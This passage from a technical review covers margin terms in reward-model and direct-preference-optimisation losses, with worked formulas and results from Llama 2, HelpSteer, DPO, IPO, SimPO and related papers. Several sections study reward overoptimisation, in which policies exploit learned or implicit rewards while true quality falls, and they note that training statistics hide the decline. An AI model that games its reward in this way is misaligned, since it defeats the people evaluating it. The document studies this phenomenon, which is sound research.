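The accuracy gains from adding a margin were small, at most 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and half a point on average. Large margins did slightly worse than no margin on near-ties. Meta's team accepted this trade-off because they thought accuracy on clearly different answers mattered most for training the policy.

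The margin also affected a smaller share of pairs as the project went on, because better policies produced responses that were harder to tell apart. For near-ties, m is zero and the loss is the plain one. This may be part of why Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives only "diminishing improvements after data scaling" as the reason.

### Where the gaps settle

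Suppose many raters compare the same two answers and 80 per cent prefer the first. The plain loss, averaged over their labels, is lowest at a gap of log 4, or 1.39. If every label now carries a margin of 1, the average loss at a gap of g is

−0.8 log σ(g − 1) − 0.2 log σ(−g − 1)

The second term is there because the minority's labels also ask for a gap of 1, in the other direction. Setting the slope to zero gives 0.8 σ(1 − g) = 0.2 σ(g + 1), which holds at g = 2.15. The gap grows by 0.77 instead of the full 1 because the minority pulls back. The same calculation gives the gaps for other levels of agreement:

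| Raters who prefer the first answer | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 4.10 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |

With a margin, the scores no longer predict how raters vote. A gap of 2.15 corresponds to 90 per cent agreement under the Bradley–Terry rule, but only 80 per cent of these raters agreed. A constant margin also reduces the relative difference between strong and weak preferences. The gap at 95 per cent agreement is about seven times the gap at 60 per cent without a margin, but only two and a half times with m = 3. The margin has to vary with strength of preference to preserve this difference. If the 60 per cent pair had a margin of 0 and the 95 per cent pair a margin of 3, the second gap would be more than fourteen times the first.

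Most real pairs have a single label, so no finite reward gap minimises their loss, with or without a margin. The gaps stay finite because the network must fit similar pairs with opposite labels, and because training stops early (Meta's team made one pass over the data). A margin keeps the gradient large for longer, so the gaps are wider when training stops.

In *Llama 2*, the margin had the side effect of pushing scores towards the extremes until they formed two clusters, and larger margins made the split sharper. Part of this may come from the scale, since the paper reports scores after squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1, where wider gaps between the raw scores would be enough to push them towards the ends.

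### Margin or weight

The rating can also go outside the logarithm, as a weight on the loss:

loss = −m log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

Weighting the labels is like showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. If all labels have the same weight, the score gap in the 80 per cent example stays at 1.39, and the scores can still be read as predictions of votes. If the majority found their answer slightly better (weight 1) and the minority found theirs much better (weight 3), the gap shrinks to 0.29.

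Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the plain, margin and weighted losses on the same 6,766 training pairs with a 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models give the better of two answers a higher score, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5 per cent and the weighted loss reached 92.7. Although the plain and margin losses tied overall, the margin raised accuracy on safety from 90.5 to 94.6 per cent and lowered it on reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the plain loss scored 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the weighted loss 93.7, but the starting model had already scored 93.0. They also selected checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, so differences of a point or less are not very reliable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* adopted the weighted loss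 because of this comparison.

Papers do not always use "margin" to mean the same thing. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin", but its values of 1, 3 and 10 multiply the loss. A margin of 10 inside the logarithm would instead keep the gradient almost at full strength until the reward gap was close to 10.

Both losses depend on ratings of preference strength, which raters find hard to give consistently. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their raw ratings reached only 0.49, rising to 0.88 after they discarded outlying ratings and pairs without a clear preference.

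### Learning the distances between ratings

Nothing in the data says that "significantly better" should mean a margin of 3 and not 1 or 10. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replace these hand-picked numbers with thresholds that the model learns together with the scores. The chance of each rating is the chance that the score gap, plus some random noise, falls between two neighbouring thresholds:

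P(rating k) = σ(ζ_(k+1) − gap) − σ(ζ_k − gap)

Here ζ_k is the lower threshold for rating k. If "slightly better" starts at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3, a gap of 2 gives "better" a probability of 35 per cent, "much better" 27 per cent and "slightly better" 20 per cent. The gap now has a target range, and moving above or below it raises the loss, whereas under the margin loss a wider gap in the labelled direction always lowers the loss.

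The experiments covered three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets and two benchmarks. The learned thresholds, in the version that treats both directions of preference alike, beat the margin loss in nine of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. Neither of the two older methods, the weighted loss and the margin loss, was clearly better. The weighted loss won five of their six comparisons on RewardBench, but the margin loss won four of six on RM-Bench, a similar benchmark.

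Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether margin-trained scores recover the strength of preference. They froze the scores, fitted thresholds to them and predicted ratings on a seven-level scale for 448 test pairs. The predictions were exactly right for 16 per cent of pairs and within one level for 49 per cent, compared with 30 and 73 per cent when the model learned scores and thresholds together. This is a poor result for a loss meant to capture strength of preference, but it may be partly due to how the thresholds were fitted. In Wang and colleagues' data, 22 per cent of pairs averaged out to no preference, so predicting "equal" every time would probably have been right for more than 16 per cent of pairs.

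The learned thresholds need their own regulariser. Once every gap lies in its correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further, so training pushes them to grow without limit. Adding a penalty on the size of the thresholds, λ‖ζ‖², prevents this. In the experiments, the thresholds grew throughout training without the penalty and settled with it. The penalty also limits the scale of the scores. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, its scores were 3.8 apart on average, against 0.5 for the model with thresholds, but some of that improvement may reflect the smaller scale.

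### Margins without ratings of strength

Many datasets record only which answer won, but another model can supply the ratings. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 sort part of a public dialogue dataset into four levels like Meta's. Training with the resulting margins raised accuracy on human labels from 60.8 to 61.7 per cent. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) compared margins based on GPT-4's scores with a constant margin and found little difference in how well the models ranked answers, although the distributions of the models' scores differed.

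Qin and colleagues then removed the outside annotator and set the margin using the reward model's own confidence. Their method computes the average score gap, μ, for each training batch. Pairs with a gap below μ get a margin of μ, and the rest keep the plain loss. In a batch with gaps of 2.0, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4, the average is 0.7. The margin increases the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap from 0.45 to 0.62 for the third pair and from 0.60 to 0.75 for the fourth, and leaves the first two unchanged.

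This reverses Meta's rule in *Llama 2*, which gives a large margin to pairs that a rater marked "significantly better". Here the large margins go to the pairs that the model separates least. *APLOT* (2025), which also uses adaptive margins, traces the idea to image-matching and similar tasks, where the margin depends on how difficult an example is. Difficulty is a poor guide to strength of preference, because a small gap in scores can mean that the model has more to learn, that the two answers are equally good, or that the label is flipped. Qin and colleagues expect margins to reduce the effect of noisy labels, but when a label is flipped and the model has correctly scored the pair the other way, their rule pushes the model harder towards the wrong label.

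Accuracy nevertheless rose for all five models on all six datasets. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, gained 6.3 points on the dialogue data. The largest, with 7 billion, gained 0.15 to 0.72 points, depending on the dataset. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off as models get larger.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, take the margin from a different kind of confidence. Their reward model, built to judge role-playing dialogue, keeps its ability to generate text, and the margin is the difference in how readily it would write the two answers:

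m = log p(y_w) − log p(y_l)

If the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer, the loss requires a larger gap between the two answers' scores. If the rejected answer is more probable, m is negative and the loss allows a small or even reversed gap. This rule therefore applies less pressure to fit labels that are doubtful according to the model's probabilities, whereas the batch-average rule applies more. However, the formula as written sums log-probabilities over every token, so a long rejected answer increases the margin regardless of its quality.

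The reported gains are much larger than in the other studies. Agreement with human judgements of whether a reply fitted the character's background rose from 56.5 per cent with the plain loss to 68.6 per cent when Fang and colleagues added both the margin and a small text-prediction loss to preserve the model's writing ability. Without the text-prediction loss, agreement was 65.0 per cent. The model trained with the plain loss was barely better than chance, and the training set had fewer than 5,000 pairs from a narrow field, so gains of this size may not carry over to large general datasets.

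*ResponseRank* (2025) describes another option, Ada-Pref, a method by Hong and colleagues that learns a scaling factor for each pair. The factor is smaller for ambiguous preferences and larger for clear ones. Ada-Pref needs no ratings of preference strength, but it can only use differences in clarity that can be inferred from the binary labels.

### Wider gaps and β

The margin is used to train the reward model but not in reinforcement learning, which uses only the scores. The best policy depends only on r/β, so wider gaps between scores have the same effect as a smaller β.

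In the 80 per cent example with β = 1, the plain gap of 1.39 multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the other by 4, while the gap of 2.15 with the margin multiplies them by 8.6. For this pair, adding the margin has the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.64. A developer who adds a margin without changing β therefore loosens the KL penalty, perhaps without noticing.

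Rescaling the scores before reinforcement learning removes most of this effect. *Llama 2* whitened the scores (rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1, as Ziegler and colleagues had done) and found this important for balancing them against the KL penalty. Adjusting β during training to keep the KL near a target does much the same.

Neither method restores the original spacing. Dividing the m = 1 gaps by 1.55 brings the 80 per cent pair back to 1.39, but leaves the 60 per cent pair at 0.47 instead of 0.41 and the 95 per cent pair at 2.51 instead of 2.94. If the scores have split into two clusters, whitening moves the clusters closer together but leaves them separate. The policy would then gain a lot from moving an answer into the upper cluster and little from improving it further. Meta's team warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of scores,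 and suggested work on calibration.

A margin that follows the raters' judgements can help the policy learn which improvements matter more. It does not penalise drift, and it applies only to labelled pairs, so it gives no direct information about answers unlike those in the dataset. It can also magnify a bias: if raters strongly preferred longer answers, larger margins on those pairs would make the reward model favour length more. Qin and colleagues' tests show that optimisation still needs a limit. They used their margin-trained reward models to pick the best of up to 256 answers, with GPT-4 and a larger reward model as judges. With a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and the smaller of their two policies, the win rate peaked when the reward model chose from eight answers.

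## Margins in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy itself on preference pairs, so a margin in the loss determines how far the policy's probabilities must move. A margin in the reward model affects the policy only through the reward model's scores.

### From the best policy to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and solve for the reward:

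r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels it:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = βh, where h = log[π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

The Bradley–Terry loss needs only this difference. Replacing the reward gap with βh, and π* with the policy in training, gives the DPO loss:

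loss = −log σ(βh)

The earlier three-answer example confirms the algebra. At β = 1, the best policy has a log-ratio of 0.13 for the good answer and −0.87 for the dull one. The log-ratio gap h is therefore 1.00, which equals the difference between the two answers' rewards, 1 and 0.

The quantity β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

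Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. Each update raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l) with strength βσ(−βh), which is greatest for the pairs the policy ranks most wrongly. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. Suppose β is 0.1, and the preferred answer has become twice as likely as under the reference model and the rejected answer half as likely. Then h is 1.39, βh is 0.14, and the loss has fallen only to 0.63. With a small β, the policy has to move far from the reference model before the updates weaken.

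In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat proximal policy optimisation on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, without generating any answers during training. But reinforcement learning measures the KL penalty on the policy's current answers, while the DPO loss contains no such measurement and β only multiplies the gap between two labelled answers.

### Different targets for the gap

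Several methods keep the log-ratio gap and change the loss applied to it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write two of them in the same terms as DPO:

SLiC-HF: loss = max(0, 1 − βh)

IPO: loss = (βh − 1)²

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) uses a hinge loss with a fixed margin. Its gradient with respect to h is the same size for every pair until βh reaches 1, and zero after that. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the squared distance from a fixed target, so it penalises a gap above the target as much as one equally far below it. IPO is usually written with its own penalty strength, τ, as (h − 1/(2τ))², which is the same as (βh − 1)² with β = 2τ, apart from a constant factor.

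A fixed target treats every pair alike. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, instead bring the varying margin of *Llama 2* into DPO:

loss = −log σ(βh − Δ), where Δ = α f(score(y_w) − score(y_l))

The scores can come from human ratings or an automatic classifier. f can be any increasing function, and α sets the strength of the offset. When α is 0, the loss is plain DPO. The offset is a soft target, as in a reward model.

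Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, use the difference in ratings to set a target probability. If m is the difference and γ a scaling constant, the target is t = σ(γm), and the loss is

loss = −t log σ(βh) − (1 − t) log σ(−βh)

This loss is lowest at βh = γm. With γ = 0.33, the target is 0.95 for answers rated nine points apart and 0.73 for answers rated three points apart. At β = 0.1, these targets correspond to h = 29.7 and h = 9.9.

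The table below gives each loss's push on βh, with every margin or target set to 1. A positive push widens the gap and a negative push narrows it.

| Loss | At βh = 0 | At βh = 1 | At βh = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| DPO with an offset | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| SLiC-HF | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Margin Matching (t = 0.73) | 0.23 | 0 | −0.22 |

Once the gap exceeds the margin, DPO with an offset keeps widening it, SLiC-HF stops widening it, and IPO and Margin Matching pull it back towards the target. IPO's pull grows in proportion to the excess, so a few pairs with very wide gaps can dominate an update. Margin Matching's pull never exceeds 1 − t, which is 0.27 here.

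SimPO (simple preference optimisation) applies a margin without a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give its loss as

loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, γ is a fixed target margin, and β only sets the scale. Suppose a preferred answer of 50 tokens has a log-probability of −60, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has −130. Their averages per token are −1.2 and −1.3, so with β = 2 the gap is 0.2. With γ = 1, the loss is 1.17. Dividing by length matters because longer answers have lower total probabilities, whatever their quality. In this example the totals differ by 70, mostly because of length. Like DPO with an offset, SimPO keeps widening the gap after reaching its margin.

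Rearranging DPO's gap shows what γ replaces:

h = log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)]

The second term acts as a margin that the reference model sets for each pair. If the reference model assigns the preferred answer ten times the probability of the other, the policy's ratio must exceed ten before h becomes positive. SimPO instead uses the same margin for every pair.

Amini and colleagues compared the offset with plain DPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They varied the settings and identified the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence. The offset method produced all of these models with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66 per cent of them with 7,500. When the gowas to avoid toxic text, it produced all of them with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57 per cent with 10,000. In both tasks, the offsets came from the same function that measured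 success, which gave the method information about the true reward that DPO lacked. Human ratings would be a noisier source of offsets. On summarisation, where the offsets did come from human scores, the offset method still beat human-written summaries more often on average than DPO did.

### One label per pair

Suppose many people judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer y_w. The average DPO loss is

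−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

which is lowest where σ(βh) = p, or h = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). For IPO the average loss is

p(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))²

and setting its slope to zero gives h = (p − ½)/τ. The hinge of SLiC-HF settles at h = 1/β for any majority short of unanimity. With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the gaps are:

| Share who prefer y_w | DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|
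| 50% | 0 | 0 | anywhere from −10 to 10 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 6 | 10 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 100% | no finite value | 10 | 10 or more |

A gap of 10 means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 22,000.

Most preference datasets hold one label per pair, so p is 1 for every pair and only the last row applies. DPO's gap then has no finite optimum, whatever the value of β. A larger β only reduces how far the policy moves for a given loss. A loss of 0.01, for example, requires a βh of 4.6, which is a gap of 46 at β = 0.1 and 9.2 at β = 0.5. Yet only 60 per cent of people might agree with the label. With enough labels for that pair, DPO would stop at a gap of 4.1 at β = 0.1, but with one label the pair looks the same in the data as one on which everyone agrees.

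In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) trace this problem to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a preference that is certain implies an infinite reward gap. The gap remains infinite when divided by β. IPO avoids this by maximising the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, minus τ times the KL divergence. Against an opponent drawn at random from the same pair, an answer that always beats the other has a win probability of 0.75 (counting a match with itself as half a win), and the other has 0.25. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by τ gives the target of 1/(2τ).

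A reward model trained on single labels has the same problem. But its score gaps are fixed once its training stops, so reinforcement learning can balance them against the KL penalty. DPO fits the labels and changes the policy in the same step, so it has no fixed reward to balance against the penalty.

Margin Matching avoids infinite gaps because any finite difference in ratings gives a target probability below 1. Label smoothing has a similar effect but uses the same target for every pair. Kim and colleagues trained two of Google's Gemma models on the datasets UltraFeedback, which contains ratings by GPT-4, and SHP, which uses the votes of Reddit readers. The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4.

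| Model and dataset | Before preference training | DPO | Margin Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GPT-4 ratings | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7B, GPT-4 ratings | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The benefit was larger with human votes, where DPO made the bigger model worse than before preference training. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, so treating each one as certain does more harm. This fits the argument about sparse labels, although votes also give Margin Matching much more information than one label per pair. IPO, which has a finite target, scored only 6.50 with the 7B model and GPT-4 ratings, below both DPO and the starting model, so a finite target was not enough by itself.

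### Same gap, different probabilities

A policy can move far from the reference model even when the gap h is finite. Jiang and colleagues point out that multiplying the probabilities of both answers by the same number leaves h unchanged. Suppose the reference model gives two labelled answers a probability of 0.45 each and all other answers 0.10 in total. A policy that gives the labelled answers 0.045 each and the rest 0.91 has a gap of zero, like the reference model, but its KL divergence is 1.8 nats if it raises the probabilities of all the other answers by the same factor. DPO and IPO would both assign this policy the same loss as the reference model.

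Rafailov and colleagues make the same point with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one with the first answer preferred to the second and one with the reverse. If the reference model gives the first two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy can give each of them half the probability, or give nearly all of it to the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a minute fraction of all possible answers, so the policy has far more unjudged answers to which it can move probability.

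They then trained a small network on a tree of possible paths, with three demonstrations and one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. Repeated DPO runs distributed that probability differently, as one would expect if many solutions fit the labels equally well. The probability of the preferred path often fell too.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

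Answers from a model trained with DPO still get worse with too much training, even though DPO has no separate proxy reward that can rise while the true reward falls. To measure this, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models (an open family built for research) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, each with seven values of β, so that the policies ended at different KL divergences from the reference model. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

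For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence at first and then fell. At the looser settings, models typically did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as training continued and the divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger models at the same β, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimisation. DPO and SLiC-HF performed about equally. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern with DPO and SLiC-HF on a dialogue dataset.

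With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent is about 3 points, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little. The rise and fall in win rate is better supported, since it appeared across methods and model sizes. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as their curve, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

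Developers would struggle to detect the decline from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC-HF, the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked pairs had almost no relation to summary quality. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both. The training loss was no more informative. Penalising length changed the balance between win rate and divergence but did not prevent the decline, which suggests that the models were exploiting more than readers' preference for long answers.

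### Reweighting old answers

One explanation is that DPO's restraint works only near the start of training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around h = 0. For DPO this gives

loss ≈ 0.69 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

The middle term widens the gap, and the squared term limits how far it widens. If both answers came from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term would match that of the KL divergence, up to a constant. But the labelled answers come from the reference model, so the match holds only while the policy is still close to that model. Once the policy has moved away, the squared term still constrains it on the labelled answers but doesn't prevent probability from moving to answers outside the dataset.

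Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the same weight that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used to retrain reward models:

weight = [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] × [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

If the preferred answer is twice as likely as under the reference model and the rejected answer is a tenth as likely, the pair gets a weight of 0.2. If the rejected answer becomes a thousandth as likely as under the reference model, the weight is 0.002, and the pair has almost no further influence. A cap on the weight stops a few pairs from dominating the updates.

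The experiments used Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a gold reward model as judge. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its regularised variants peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then declined. The reweighted version kept improving or stayed level through two passes over the data and settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference model than the other methods and won more often, so it does more than strengthen the penalty. With the best cap, it won about 92 per cent of comparisons with the dataset's preferred summaries.

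Gains on general dialogue were smaller. On a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's preferred one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for DPO. On MT-bench, the model scored 5.44 and DPO scored 5.39.

The average probability ratio fell during training, so the updates shrank automatically. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as early stopping without a validation set. The smaller updates halt the drift but do little to reverse it, because a pair whose two answers have both become improbable gets almost no weight. The theory also assumes that the reference model gives some probability to every answer the policy can produce, and the dataset contains only a small sample of those answers.

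### When the policy cannot express the reward

More labels would give DPO a finite gap on every pair, but not necessarily the right policy. The derivation assumes the policy can represent any distribution over answers. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and answer, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one that the policy can express. Closeness depends on how often the dataset compares each pair.

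In one example, three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, so each answer has a probability of one third and the average true reward is 1. Suppose nearly all the labels compare A with C. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that 73 per cent of these comparisons favour A, and at β = 1 DPO matches this share by setting θ to 1. The probabilities become 0.67 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.24 for C. B, the best answer, is now the least likely, and the average true reward has fallen to 0.85.

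This can happen even when the labels are correct and plentiful. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have set θ to about −0.5 and raised B's probability to 0.51. Reinforcement learning with the same limited policy and an accurate reward model would raise that probability to about two thirds, because it averages the reward over the policy's own answers and does not depend on which pairs people compared.

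The remedy, AuxDPO, gives every labelled answer an extra adjustable number, δ:

loss = −log σ(βh + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)) + λ × penalty

Each pair therefore has a learned offset. δ is meant to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. Without a restriction, δ could absorb the whole reward and leave the policy unchanged. The penalty prevents this by keeping the average of δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) close to zero, so that δ cannot include anything that would have moved the policy under reinforcement learning. In the example, A and B must then have the same δ. Changing δ can explain the labels on A and C, but only changing θ can explain the preference for B over A.

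Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before preference training, 27.1 after DPO, 31.7 after IPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from the test's subjects, DPO reached 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO 52.0. These scores measure knowledge and reasoning more than what people prefer. The theory assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference model, so it applies less well to the loosely constrained runs where overoptimisation is worst.

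### SimPO's counterpart in online training

SimPO performs well on fixed datasets, even though it has no reference model to limit drift. Çağatan and Akgün connect it to an older method, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy (a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability):

objective = E[r(y)] + α × entropy

The best policy under this objective is π(y) = e^(r(y)/α)/Z. Solving for the reward and subtracting r(y_l) from r(y_w), as in the derivation of DPO, gives a gap of α log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)]. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the response's length and subtracts a target margin, but these are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation.

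If the two methods share an objective, the entropy bonus might also replace the KL penalty in online training, where the policy generates new answers and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün tried this on Reddit summaries with the same three Pythia model sizes, dividing the bonus by answer length. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every model soon overoptimised, although training with a KL penalty worked well at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved steadily, but it did just as well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised at all six bonus strengths they tried and never beat its starting point, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

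When the policy makes an answer much more likely than the reference model does, the KL penalty on that answer grows and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus grows whenever an answer becomes less likely, regardless of the answer's probability under the reference model. In runs that went wrong, the bonus kept rising, and limiting each update to a tiny step did not prevent the decline. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each setting had only one run, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable may be partly chance.

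Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works on fixed data because the dataset and the target margin γ partly replace the reference model. They found that the average value of log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] stayed within a fairly narrow range during a DPO run, so replacing it with a constant may lose little. That explains how SimPO can resemble DPO, but neither method has a finite optimum with one label per pair. A large margin combined with a high learning rate can make overoptimisation worse.

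### Learning margins by comparing preferences

Offset DPO and Margin Matching need to know how much better one answer is, and raters find it hard to give such numbers consistently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask for another comparison instead. An annotator sees two preference pairs and says which contains the stronger preference. The weaker pair's gap then becomes the margin for the stronger pair:

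loss = −log σ(βh_strong − m), where m is βh_weak, limited to the range from 0 to 10

If the stronger pair has a βh of 1.0 and the weaker pair 0.8, the loss is 0.60. Training treats m as a fixed number because otherwise it could lower the loss by shrinking or reversing the weaker pair's gap, even though that pair's label may be correct. The stronger pair's gap can keep growing after it passes m, and if that pair is the weaker one in another comparison, its wider gap raises the margin there. Early versions of the loss were unstable for this reason, so Chittepu and colleagues added the limit of 10 and computed m from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

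They tried two ways of choosing the comparisons. The first, random sampling, pairs preferences at random, so strong preferences appear more often on the side that receives the update. The second, iterative sampling, gives each preference an equal number of comparisons with weaker ones. In the main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, with two comparisons for each preference. They measured win rates using UltraRM, a larger reward model also trained on UltraFeedback, as the judge.

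| Method | Win rate against plain DPO (%) | Accuracy on held-out pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | 71.2 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 54.9 | 71.2 |
| Margin from rating scores | 61.3 | 71.9 |
| Loss weighted by rating scores | 53.7 | 72.1 |
| Preference comparisons, random | 62.4 | 71.1 |
| Preference comparisons, iterative | 57.8 | 80.0 |

Random sampling, which used only the order of the scores, did slightly better than using the scores directly. Iterative sampling was far better at ranking held-out pairs but produced worse answers than random sampling, which is further evidence that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the policy. Random sampling also ranked first under a second, independent reward model. It was trained for twice as many steps as the other margin methods, but giving those methods a second training pass did not close the gap.

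With only 7,500 preferences, random sampling beat plain DPO up to 77 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for margins taken from the scores. This lead needed at least four comparisons per preference, and therefore many more training steps. With one comparison per preference, random sampling won 57 per cent of the time, less than the score-based margin. With sixteen, its win rate fell to 72 per cent.

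All these comparisons came from AI-generated scores. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared the preferences directly, and its answers matched the order implied by the scores 75 per cent of the time. The random version, trained on 5,000 preferences labelled this way, won 62 per cent of comparisons with plain DPO, while the score-based margin won 57 per cent. These experiments did not test whether people can compare the strength of two preferences more reliably than they can rate the strength of one.

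Chittepu and colleagues tested how much the method depends on accurate margin labels by flipping 10, 30 or 50 per cent of them. A flip reversed which preference counted as stronger but left the preferred answer in each pair unchanged. At 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information about strength, both versions produced worse answers and their gaps tracked the rating differences less closely, so accurate labels had been helping. But the iterative version's accuracy on held-out pairs rose slightly. Its large lead in accuracy therefore probably came from giving weak preferences more training rather than from accurate margin labels.

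## Adding a likelihood term on preferred answers

The DPO loss depends only on the log-ratio gap between the two labelled answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. If both start with a probability of 0.010 and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.005 and the rejected one to 0.001, the gap widens from 0 to 1.61, but the policy produces the preferred answer half as often as before.

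*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred answer's probability. The displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The usual remedy is to add a likelihood term, a loss that directly raises the preferred answer's probability.

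### How one update moves both answers

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what a small training step does to each answer. Let g_w be the gradient of log π(y_w), the direction in which the parameters must move to raise that log-probability fastest, and let g_l be the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. To a first approximation, this gives

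change in log π(y_w) = c (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π(y_l) = c (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

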